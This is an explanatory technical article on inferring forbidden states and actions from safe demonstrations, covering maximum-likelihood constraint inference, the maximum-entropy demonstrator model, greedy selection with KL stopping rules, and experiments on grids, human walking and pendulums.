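# Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations by maximum likelihood and maximum entropy

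## The problem and the model of a nearly optimal demonstrator

Constraint inference is the task of working out which states or actions a demonstrator treats as forbidden, given the demonstrator's goal and recorded behaviour. The literature calls this problem inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial to collect as much reward as it can, and it has applications in robot control and driving. Engineers in these fields can usually specify a task's goal, but it is much harder to list every rule a sensible person would follow while pursuing it. Demonstrations provide evidence of those rules.

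*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a cartoon. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a map and earns more reward the faster it reaches the bottom-right corner. It can cross either of two bridges, and the lower one gives the shorter route. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there learns to take the lower bridge and is eaten in the real world. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. A learner that knows the reward can see that the expert gave up reward by taking the longer route, and can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

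### What the learner has and what it seeks

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task with states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which an action leads to the next state, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the demonstrator. The total reward of a trajectory is

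R(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained MDP adds a cost for each state-action pair and a budget. The best policy has the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. If the budget is above zero, the constraint is soft. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an agent may then enter a very costly state if it does so rarely enough. A budget of zero gives a hard constraint, which the agent may never violate. The size of the cost then no longer matters, and the constraint reduces to a list of forbidden state-action pairs, the constraint set C. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, arguing that safety rules and physical limits are often hard.

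Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also work with hard constraints. A constraint can forbid a state, an action in every state, or a feature, meaning every state-action pair with some property, such as driving on grass. To impose C on an MDP, they delete the forbidden actions from each state, which may leave some states with no actions. If transitions are deterministic, an agent can foresee these dead ends, so they also delete the actions that lead to them, and repeat this until nothing changes. The remaining trajectories are the feasible ones.

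The learner starts with a nominal MDP, a model of the task with the known reward but without the unknown constraints. Scobee and Sastry describe two ways to obtain one. A generic nominal model is deliberately too broad. A model of cars in general might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², while one particular car on one particular road stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. The inferred constraints narrow the general model to that car. Legal and physical limits both appear in the data as state-action pairs that never occur. A baseline nominal model is a snapshot of a system from a time when somebody understood it well, and the constraints then represent whatever has changed since. For example, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used it to look for an obstacle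 in recordings of people walking through the same space with the obstacle present.

The learner has the reward, the nominal MDP (either an explicit model or just a simulator to train in), and a set of demonstrations. The demonstrations must not violate any constraint. If even one of them crosses a forbidden state, Scobee and Sastry's method can no longer infer that constraint. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) adds two conditions that other papers tend to leave implicit. The known reward must not already penalize violations of the unknown constraint, and each demonstration must earn a reward within a stated fraction of the best that the constraints allow. The goal is to infer the constraint set that would explain the demonstrations. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*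 (2025) describes constraints intuitively as forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not.

### Learning constraints instead of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older and better-known problem, takes the constraints as given and looks for the reward function that the demonstrator is maximising. This reward function is not unique. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal and so fits any behaviour. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed, because infinitely many rewards fit the same expert.

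Demonstrations are even harder to interpret when both the reward and the constraints are unknown. A detour could mean that the demonstrator dislikes the short route, enjoys the long one, or is not allowed to take the short one. Once the reward is fixed, the learner can calculate how much reward the demonstrator gave up by taking the detour, and only a constraint or a mistake can explain the loss. Fixing the reward therefore makes it possible in principle to identify the constraints, which is the reason Liu and colleagues give for why ICRL methods assume an observable reward. But it does not always single out one answer, and they also show a single demonstrated path that three different forbidden regions explain equally well.

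The model assumes that the learner knows the reward. Anwar and colleagues argue that most tasks involve doing one thing while avoiding certain others, and that the thing to be done is often easy to encode. This is plausible for a driver's travel time. However, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) counts a completely known reward among the restrictive assumptions of earlier work. If the reward leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, the learner can mistake an ordinary preference for a prohibition.

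### Reasoning from the routes nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) had already turned the intuition behind the two bridges into an algorithm. It uses cost instead of reward, so a lower-cost trajectory is better. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, any lower-cost trajectory that completes the same task and obeys the known constraints must break an unknown one, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

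Finding the lower-cost trajectories is the laborious part, and Chou and colleagues do it by hit-and-run sampling. The algorithm starts from one point in the set of lower-cost trajectories, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps it inside the set, and repeats. In the limit, the samples cover the set uniformly. The method then divides the space into cells and marks each one 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. The marks must sum to zero along every demonstration and to at least one along every lower-cost trajectory. An integer-programming solver searches for an assignment that meets these conditions.

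Knowing that a trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell is weak evidence, because it could be any cell along the trajectory. Chou and colleagues narrow the possibilities by holding most of a demonstration fixed and resampling a short stretch. When a lower-cost trajectory differs from the demonstration at a single point, that point must be unsafe, which rules out up to half of the candidate sets.

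In one small example, demonstrators on a 5×5 grid take the shortest path around a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstrations, each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 33.5 million.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets consistent with the demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Sets still consistent once cheaper trajectories count as unsafe | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

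The last three sets differ on which of two cells are unsafe: the first, the second, or both. No start and goal exist for which a better path than the demonstrator's runs through just one of the two, so more demonstrations would not show which set is correct. Chou and colleagues also prove a more general limit: if an agent moves at most a distance Δx per step, their method can prove unsafe only an outer shell of the forbidden region, Δx thick. A path to the interior must first land in that shell, which could be the only unsafe part of the path. A straight-line demonstration by someone who minimises distance also reveals no unsafe cells, since there is no shorter path to compare it with.

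Three candidates out of 33 million is a good result, but it comes from a toy grid, and even with more data the conditions never rule out calling an unvisited cell unsafe. The set of all unvisited cells always satisfies them, and in a larger space so do many smaller sets. Chou and colleagues offer two ways to proceed. One is to keep only the cells that are unsafe in every solution, which gives a guarantee but in their experiments tended to leave out much of the true region. The other is to let an "energy" function choose among the solutions, for instance by favouring smooth shapes. Scobee and Sastry object that the method gives no way to decide which energy function to use. The objection is fair, because the choice among consistent constraints then depends on the analyst's taste.

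The argument also depends heavily on the demonstrator being optimal. If people dawdle or misjudge, they may have failed to find a safe trajectory with a lower cost. Chou and colleagues allow for this with a tolerance δ. A trajectory is then certainly unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ, and few trajectories may meet this condition when δ is large. For human steering recorded in a driving simulator, they set the probability that a trajectory was unsafe by hand. It was 1 for trajectories below 90% of the demonstration's cost and fell linearly to zero above that.

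### The maximum-entropy model

That scale roughly models how people err. The maximum-entropy model is more principled because it gives every trajectory a probability that depends on its reward.

Ziebart and colleagues developed it for IRL, with taxi drivers in mind, whose recorded routes are noisy and often suboptimal. They drew on the principle of maximum entropy, a rule of inference from the 1950s that links information theory with statistical mechanics: among all the probability distributions that fit what is known, choose the one that assumes least beyond it. What they took as known was the average amount of each road feature in the drivers' routes. The least committed distribution with those averages turns out to be exponential in the reward. Scobee and Sastry carry it over to tasks with a known reward and unknown constraints:

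P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z if ξ is feasible, and P(ξ) = 0 if it is not

The rationality coefficient β measures how strongly the demonstrator favours higher reward. When β is zero, all feasible trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity, the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser. Between these extremes, the odds of one feasible trajectory against another are exp(β × the difference in their rewards), so trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each unit of lost reward makes a trajectory less likely by the same factor. Even a feasible trajectory with low reward remains possible. Liu and colleagues connect this to bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for satisfactory decisions instead of optimal ones.

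The partition function Z is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) over all feasible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Z matters for constraint inference because closing a route removes that route's term from the sum, which makes every remaining trajectory more probable, and by more if the closed route was a good one. Computing Z by listing trajectories is practical only in small cases, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the task. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the final states, adding up the exponentiated rewards state by state. Even that fails in large or continuous domains, and *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies estimating Z as the main computational challenge in maximum-entropy IRL. The formula is exact only where actions have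 deterministic outcomes.

The model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues show why this matters with an example of three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential rule separately at each junction gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each, only because of where the roads fork. A ranking of constraints based on such a model would be distorted in the same way.

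Ziebart and colleagues tested how well the model describes real people, using GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and learning the rewards from a fifth of the trips. On the held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of the distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a prediction of the fastest route. The advantage is statistically significant but small, and only 53% of trips matched the prediction over at least 90% of their distance. The model is an adequate approximation of how people choose routes on roads when the reward is fitted to the drivers in question.

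The two-bridge example, with invented numbers, shows why ranking constraints requires a model of noisy choice. Suppose each step reduces the reward by one unit, and the three routes take 6 steps over the lower bridge, 10 over the upper bridge, and 14 around the end of the river. The demonstrator takes the upper bridge. The table gives the probability of that choice under four constraint sets.

| Routes closed to the demonstrator | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β → ∞ |
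|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.018 | 0 |
| The 14-step route | 0.40 | 0.018 | 0 |
| The lower bridge | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand column follows the reasoning of Chou and colleagues. A perfect optimiser would never take the upper bridge with the lower one open, so the lower bridge must be closed, and the third and fourth rows are equal. At β = 1, the closures can be ranked. Closing the lower bridge makes the observed choice about 55 times as probable. Closing the 14-step route makes almost no difference, because hardly anyone would take it even if it were open, so its absence from the demonstrations needs no explanation.

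The bottom row shows the problem with using likelihood alone. Likelihood never falls when a constraint closes routes that nobody demonstrated, so maximising it always favours forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little.

Much also depends on β. Scobee and Sastry drop it from their notation by folding it into the reward, which is legitimate because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the demonstrator's choices as multiplying β by ten. But a learner that "knows the reward" must then know its scale too. At β = 0.1, a single trip over the upper bridge is evidence that the lower one is closed by a factor of only 1.9, and it takes five independent trips to bring the factor to about 24. A learner that assumed β = 1 for the same demonstrator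 would reach a factor of 55 after one trip, even if the demonstrator took the upper bridge by mistake.

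## Choosing the most likely constraint, one at a time

With the reward and its scale β fixed, the constraint set C is the only unknown in the maximum-entropy model. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraint sets as equally likely before seeing the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the most probable set given the demonstrations is therefore the one that makes them most probable, so the learner can search for the maximum-likelihood constraint set.

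### What a constraint does to the likelihood

Take N demonstrations, each made independently of the others. With β folded into the reward, the probability of the whole collection D is

P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

as long as every demonstration is feasible under C. If C forbids even one step that a demonstrator took, the probability is zero.

The reward and the demonstrations are given, so the numerator is the same for every C. Among the constraint sets that no demonstration violates, the most likely is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C).

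Z(C) is what remains of the nominal sum, Z(∅), after C has removed some trajectories from it. Each trajectory's term divided by Z(∅) is that trajectory's probability in the nominal MDP. If p(C) stands for the combined nominal probability of all the trajectories that C removes, then

Z(C) = Z(∅) × (1 − p(C))

P(D | C) = P(D | ∅) / (1 − p(C))ᴺ

The most likely constraint rules out trajectories with the greatest possible total probability while still allowing every demonstration. These probabilities describe how an agent would behave without the unknown constraints, and the learner only has to compute them once to score every candidate.

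In an invented example, three routes lead to a goal. The shortest passes through a place x and has reward −4, the middle route has reward −5, and the longest passes through a place z and has reward −6. With β = 1, the exponentiated rewards are 0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0025. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the first row of the table. All ten demonstrations take the middle route.

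| Forbidden places | Route through x | Middle route | Route through z | Probability that all ten take the middle route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.0000008 |
| z | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| x | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.044 |
| x and z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Forbidding x removes 0.665 of the probability and makes each demonstration about three times as likely, so ten demonstrations together become about 57,000 times as likely. Forbidding z alone removes 0.090 and makes the ten demonstrations together only 2.6 times as likely.

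The last row has the highest likelihood because maximizing likelihood alone means forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do. In a larger task, that is most of what is possible. For example, a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves per cell has 648 state-action pairs. Ten demonstrations of twelve steps each use at most 120 of them, so unrestricted maximum likelihood forbids at least 528.

### Keeping the constraint set small

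Scobee and Sastry discuss three remedies, all of which narrow the choice before or during the search.

One approach is to let the learner choose only from a library of plausible constraints. An earlier robotics project by McPherson, Scobee and others built such a library using reachability theory, which calculates the states from which a system can no longer avoid a collision. A library works well when somebody understands the system well enough to write it, but it cannot contain a rule that nobody thought of.

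Another is to charge for size. Liu and colleagues write the objective in this form as

ln p(C) − α|C|

where |C| is the size of the constraint set and α is the price of each extra member. In the three-route example, the learner forbids z along with x if α is below about 0.13, and forbids only x if α is higher. Nothing in the demonstrations says what α should be. The search is also expensive, because the learner has to compare combinations of constraints and their number doubles with every new candidate.

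Scobee and Sastry consider only minimal constraints and add them greedily. A minimal constraint forbids a single state, action or feature. Their grid world, described below, has 81 cells, eight moves and two coloured features that a constraint might forbid, so there are 91 candidates. These can be combined in more than 10²⁷ ways, but a greedy learner scores at most 91 candidates in each round. It adds the best one to the set, recalculates how the demonstrator would behave under the enlarged set, and repeats.

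Because the score is always the share of trajectories removed, the learner can compare a forbidden cell directly with a forbidden action or type of terrain. Scobee and Sastry count this among the method's main advantages. However, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) note in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* that a large region tends to score higher than a small one simply because it lies on more trajectories and so can "explain away" more of the demonstrator's odd behaviour. They recommend candidate regions of equal size. If a list mixes single cells with features spread over a dozen cells, the greedy learner will tend to choose the broader prohibition as long as no demonstration contradicts it.

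### Counting trajectories instead of visits

To score the candidates, the learner needs the share of trajectories that would touch each state, action or feature at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' method for maximum-entropy IRL already calculates a related quantity, the expected number of touches per trajectory, but the two can differ a lot. If 10% of trajectories cross a muddy patch five times each, the expected number of crossings is 0.5, the same as for a bridge that half of all trajectories cross once. Yet forbidding the mud removes 10% of the trajectories, while forbidding the bridge removes 50%.

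Scobee and Sastry therefore change the forward half of the algorithm. The backward half stays as it was, and produces the policy of a noisily optimal demonstrator for each time step. The forward half then moves through time from the starting state, keeping two kinds of numbers for every state:

- the probability of being in that state at that time;
- for each feature, the probability of being in that state at that time and having already touched the feature.

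When an action touches a feature, the algorithm adds only the trajectories that had not touched it before. If 30% of trajectories are in a certain cell at step 6, and a third of those have already crossed mud, then a muddy step from that cell adds 20 percentage points to the mud total, because the other 10 are already counted. For each feature, the algorithm then passes two numbers on to the next states in proportion to the policy. The first is the share of trajectories in the current state, and the second is the share that are in that state and have touched the feature. At the final step, it sums the second number over all states to get the share of trajectories that ever touched the feature. The algorithm also treats states and actions as features, such as "being in cell 14" or "moving diagonally".

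One run scores every candidate. The learner then crosses out the candidates that some demonstration touched and takes the highest score among those left.

### How far greedy selection can fall short

Scobee and Sastry recognised a familiar problem here. In the maximum-coverage problem, somebody has a collection of overlapping sets and wants to choose a fixed number of them so that together they cover as much weight as possible. In constraint inference the things to cover are trajectories, each weighted by its probability, and a constraint covers the trajectories that it removes. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, but the greedy method comes with a guarantee. After i rounds, it has removed at least

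1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best possible combination of i constraints would remove. The fraction is 1 for a single constraint, 0.75 for two, 0.70 for three and 0.67 for six, and it never falls below 0.63.

The proof uses the gap between how much the best i constraints remove and how much the greedy learner has removed so far. Adding all of the best i constraints would close this gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/i of it alone. The greedy learner picks the constraint that removes the most, so it closes at least that much. Each round therefore leaves at most (i − 1)/i of the gap, and i rounds leave at most ((i − 1)/i)^i of the original gap.

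The guarantee applies to the probability removed, but the learner maximizes likelihood, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. If the best pair of constraints removes 99% of the probability, it makes each demonstration 100 times as likely. A greedy pair that only just meets the bound removes about 74% and makes each demonstration about four times as likely. For the joint likelihood of ten demonstrations, both factors are raised to the tenth power.

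It also does not guarantee that the chosen constraints are real. For example, there might be five routes and two places, u and v, that the demonstrator must avoid.

| Route passes through | u only | u and w | w and v | v only | None of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Every demonstrator takes the last route. Routes through w, which is actually allowed, have half of the total probability, while routes through u have 0.45, as do routes through v, so the greedy learner forbids w first. It then forbids u and v, because each still accounts for a large share of the remaining probability. The final set contains both real constraints and a false one. More demonstrations of the same task would not correct the mistake, since every route through w also passes through u or v and no demonstrator will ever take one. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm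 never withdraws an earlier choice. A final check would be enough in this case, because once u and v are forbidden, forbidding w rules out no further routes, and the learner could drop it without making the demonstrations less likely.

### When to stop

Greedy selection only slows the progress towards forbidding everything, so it needs a stopping rule. A threshold on the likelihood itself would be awkward, because the likelihood falls as demonstrations are added, even if the demonstrators all behave identically. In the three-route example with nothing forbidden, two demonstrations of the middle route have probability 0.06 and ten have probability 0.0000008.

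Scobee and Sastry instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two agree. Here it compares the frequencies of trajectories in the demonstrations with the model's predicted probabilities. The learner stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. In the example, the demonstrations all take one route, so the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that route's predicted probability. It starts at 1.41. Forbidding x lowers it by 1.09, to 0.31, and forbidding z as well lowers it by the remaining 0.31. Both reductions exceed 0.1, the threshold Scobee and Sastry use in their experiments, so a learner with that threshold accepts both constraints.

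Whether the algorithm should accept z depends on the number of demonstrations, but the stopping rule gives the same answer for two as for ten. If only x were off limits, ten independent demonstrators would all take the middle route with probability 0.731¹⁰, or 0.044, which is low enough to make a ban on z a reasonable guess. Two demonstrators would both take it with probability 0.53, so their choices are almost no evidence for the ban.

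A little algebra shows why. When all demonstrations are feasible, the reduction in KL divergence from a new constraint is

−ln(1 − p)

where p is the share of the still-feasible probability that the constraint removes. The number of demonstrations does not appear. A threshold of 0.1 simply means that the learner accepts any candidate that no demonstration touched and that lies on more than 9.5% of the remaining probability. Since p is a share of what remains, each accepted constraint also makes the next one easier to accept. At the outset, z lies on 9.0% of the probability and would just miss the threshold. Once x has gone, its share is 26.9%. Had an eleventh demonstrator walked through x, the learner could no longer forbid x, z alone would fall short, and the inferred constraint set would be empty.

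More demonstrations also help because they give people more chances to visit permitted places. If forbidding a permitted place would reduce the divergence by d, the chance that N independent demonstrators all miss it is e^(−dN). At d = 0.1, this is 0.90 for one demonstration, 0.37 for ten and 0.00005 for a hundred. A fixed threshold of 0.1 is therefore lax with ten demonstrations and very strict with a hundred. A threshold of 3/N would keep the chance of an accidental gap at or below 5% for each candidate, though a stricter threshold would be better with many candidates.

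Stocking and colleagues turn the same calculation into a statement of confidence. If q is the probability, before any demonstrations, that the constraint exists, and p is the share of nominal trajectories that would violate it, its probability after N demonstrations without a violation is

q / (q + (1 − p)ᴺ(1 − q))

(The published formula has a minus sign where Bayes' rule requires a plus.) The derivation assumes at most one constraint. Applied to z, with x taken as known and q = 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.96 after ten demonstrations and 0.65 after two. A probability is more informative than a yes or no from a threshold, but it requires a prior, and Stocking and colleagues found that the calculation soon becomes intractable when several constraints may be present.

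The threshold remains in use despite these objections. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* learns the individual preferences of different groups of experts along with the constraints they share. It still updates the constraints by greedy search over states that no expert visited, and it rejects candidates that improve the likelihood by less than a threshold.

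### Results in a grid world

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a problem whose true constraints they knew. An agent travels across a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner and can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. The reward is minus the distance travelled. Some cells produce a "green" feature and others a "blue" one. The true environment forbids a feature, some actions and some cells, but the learner's nominal model includes none of these constraints.

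From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm selected six constraints, all of them real. The first was a feature, the second an action, and the other four were cells. However, the simulated demonstrators followed the maximum-entropy model exactly, and the learner knew both the reward and its scale. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence of how it performs when they fail.

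The experimenters then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten independent draws for each setting. They measured the false-positive rate, the proportion of selected constraints that were not in the true environment. This rate rose as the threshold fell, because the algorithm continued to accept constraints that explained less and less. Adding demonstrations lowered the rate, as the formula for accidental gaps predicts. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations extremely well, but many of its constraints were false. The experimenters chose a threshold of 0.1 because it gave few false positives when there were enough demonstrations and still matched the behaviour well.

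A good match to the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right. Later work on the same grid also found a conflict between matching the demonstrations and avoiding false positives. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) estimates the probability that each state is constrained and counts the state as forbidden if that probability is above a cut-off. Over ten sets of 100 demonstrations, a cut-off of 0.6 gave the best combination of few false positives and a close match. Cut-offs above 0.7 reduced false positives further but worsened the match, because the method missed too many constraints. The method matched the demonstrations about as closely as Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm. In an earlier version of the comparison, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the newer method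 did better than the greedy algorithm when demonstrations were few, as one would expect, and about the same when they were plentiful.

The algorithm also missed a real constraint, which forbids moving diagonally up and to the left. None of the 100 demonstrations contains that move, but the goal lies to the right, so almost nobody would move up and left even if they were free to, and forbidding the move removes almost no probability.

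Any method that reasons from a known reward can detect a constraint only where the reward would otherwise have led the demonstrator. With a threshold of 0.1, this method detects a constraint only if more than 9.5% of the trajectories still thought possible run into it. Missing the others does little harm for the task at hand, because an agent pursuing the same reward will rarely run into them either. But the prohibition on moving up and left would matter a great deal to an agent travelling from the bottom-right corner to the top-left, because that would otherwise be its best move.

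A greedy learner that keeps going after it has used up the detectable constraints can start adding false ones. This happened in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021), which extended the method to environments where actions have random outcomes and tested it on 100 simulated demonstrations in another grid. The gains in likelihood were large at first and dropped off after the fourth constraint. The fifth was still correct, but the remaining true constraints lay outside the area that the demonstrators had covered, and the sixth choice was a false one right on the edge of that area. Such errors are to be expected there because demonstrators are fairly likely to enter a cell next to a busy route. If none of them happens to enter it, forbidding that cell removes more probability than forbidding a distant cell that contains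 a real obstacle.

If demonstrations of one task cannot reveal a constraint, the learner can ask for demonstrations of another. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this for continuous spaces, using a different model of the demonstrator. Its algorithm estimates where the constraints are and how uncertain that estimate is, then repeatedly gives the demonstrator new start and goal states chosen to reduce the uncertainty. This requires a demonstrator who can take requests, so it cannot be done when the learner has only existing recordings.

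### People walking around an obstacle

In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal with an obstacle on the floor between them. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and converted each path into a sequence of cells. They used a distance-based reward that they had learned from walks through the empty space. The only candidate constraints in this test were single cells, and the threshold was again 0.1.

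The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the cells that the obstacle occupied, but those made visits to the others unlikely. The rule about detectability therefore applies within a single obstacle. Once a few cells block the direct way through, hardly any predicted paths reach the cells behind them, so the algorithm does not add those cells to the set. The marked cells are enough to predict how people walk, but they do not show the obstacle's full outline. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, at the risk of more errors.

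It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. Chance could account for some of this. If each volunteer walked once, the probability that all sixteen would miss a permitted cell that only just meets the threshold is about 0.20, and the floor had many cells. Scobee's doctoral thesis, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), suggests another explanation. He compared the volunteers' paths with the predictions of two models, one with the true obstacle and one with the estimated constraints. The second model fitted better, with more of the predicted traffic to the left of the obstacle, which was closer to what people did. Scobee concludes that the algorithm was maximising likelihood as intended, and that something missing from the model was influencing the volunteers.

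If so, the false constraints reflect a real pattern in how people walked, but misrepresent it as a prohibition. People may have had some reason to favour the left. The nominal reward could not represent that preference because it was derived from walks on an empty floor, where there was no side to choose. The learner could account for avoided cells only by forbidding them. More walks from the same people would probably not have helped, because a shared habit does not average out. The three extra cells improve predictions of where the next volunteer will walk, but a robot that treated them as forbidden would avoid empty floor.

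### From grids to continuous motion

The floor in the obstacle study was easy to divide into cells because a person can step from any cell to its neighbour. Most physical systems are harder to divide this way. A pendulum swinging quickly to the left cannot be slightly to the right a moment later, whatever force anyone applies, so a grid that allows moves between all neighbouring cells would include physically impossible trajectories.

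Stocking and colleagues deal with this by simulating the physics. They divide the state space into cells by splitting the range of each variable into equal intervals, and choose a small set of possible control forces. For each cell and each force, they start the simulated system at the centre of the cell, apply the force for a fixed time step and take the cell it lands in as the next state. They also record every candidate constraint region that the system passed through on the way, because otherwise the modelled agent could jump over a forbidden region between steps. The learner only has to check which candidate regions each demonstrated path entered, so the demonstrations don't need to be discretized.

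Their main test was a simulated pendulum, whose state has two dimensions, angle and angular velocity. The demonstrator had five seconds to bring it from one state to another with as little effort as possible while avoiding one forbidden region. The candidates were 100 equal regions that together covered the state space. Stocking and colleagues tried two forbidden regions and drew 100 random pairs of start and goal states for each. After they discarded the pairs whose goal the pendulum could not reach in five seconds, 65 demonstrations remained.

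They varied the number of cells in the learner's model from 100 to 1,600. With a suitable time step, nine demonstrations were enough to place the true region among the five most likely of the 100 candidates. The coarsest model was sensitive to the time step and did badly at 0.2 seconds, because the pendulum often could not leave its cell in that time and the model treated it as standing still. With 400 cells or more, the results were stable. Finer grids simulated the pendulum more accurately but barely improved constraint inference, which only requires knowing roughly which regions people would pass through. Ranking the true region in the top five is a weaker result than identifying it. Since the start and goal states were random, some of the demonstrations probably would not have gone near that region even if it had been allowed.

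The other test was motivated by lower back pain. People who have it may move in unusual ways to avoid positions that hurt, and doctors often cannot tell which joint is responsible. Biomechanics researchers model standing up from a chair as an upside-down pendulum that can change its length. Its four state dimensions are angle, length and the speed at which each changes. Stocking and colleagues divided angle and length into ten intervals each and the two speeds into five each, giving 2,500 cells. From five simulated demonstrations, the two most likely of 100 candidate regions closely matched the forbidden region, even though that region did not line up with the grid. The calculation took about five minutes on a single processor core. Almost all of it can be done in advance if the start and goal are known, so the constraint would be available almost immediately after a patient stood up. However,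 no patients took part, and the simulated demonstrators minimised exactly the effort that the learner assumed. It is not known whether people in pain do the same.

The saving on the two speeds was necessary. With k intervals for each of d dimensions, a grid has kᵈ cells.

| Intervals per dimension | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 | 6 billion |
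| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 400 | 160,000 | 64 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Six dimensions describe the position and velocity of a point moving through space, and fourteen describe the angles and speeds of a robot arm with seven joints. The simple pendulum gave stable results with 400 cells, or 20 intervals per dimension. At that resolution, the four-dimensional model would have 64 times as many cells as the one that took five minutes. If the running time is proportional to the number of cells, the four-dimensional model would take more than five hours and a six-dimensional model about three months.

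This estimate is optimistic because it keeps the number of candidate regions at 100. If every cell is a candidate, the computation grows much faster. McPherson and colleagues report that their method and Scobee and Sastry's original method both require computation on the order of |S|²(|S| + |A|) for |S| states and |A| actions. Doubling the number of cells then multiplies the computation by about eight, and refining the four-dimensional model from 2,500 cells to 160,000 multiplies it by about 260,000.

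*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* avoids the grid by sampling. It trains a policy by deep reinforcement learning to behave like the maximum-entropy demonstrator, then uses trajectories generated from that policy to estimate how likely the demonstrator would be to violate a constraint. The estimate's precision depends on the number of sampled trajectories, not on the number of dimensions. If the true probability is 10%, a thousand independent trajectories estimate it with a standard error of about one percentage point. The difficulty is instead in training a policy that accurately follows the maximum-entropy distribution.

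## Learning a constraint function with a neural network

Sampling trajectories from a trained policy removes the need for a grid when calculating the likelihood, but a greedy learner still needs a list of candidate constraints to score. In a continuous space, someone has to write that list, and if the true boundary cuts across the candidate regions, the learner can only approximate it. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network that evaluates every state-action pair directly. They need only a simulator in which an agent can practise, not a table of transition probabilities.

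### From an indicator to a score

In the maximum-entropy model, feasibility is a switch, 1 for a feasible trajectory and 0 for any other. Anwar and colleagues replace the switch with a feasibility function ζ(s, a), the output of a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The last layer of the network is a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the pair looks permitted, and a score near 0 means that it looks forbidden. The score of a whole trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps:

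ζ(ξ) = ζ(s₁, a₁) × ζ(s₂, a₂) × … × ζ(s_T, a_T)

One step with a score near zero therefore brings the whole trajectory's score close to zero, just as one forbidden step makes a trajectory infeasible.

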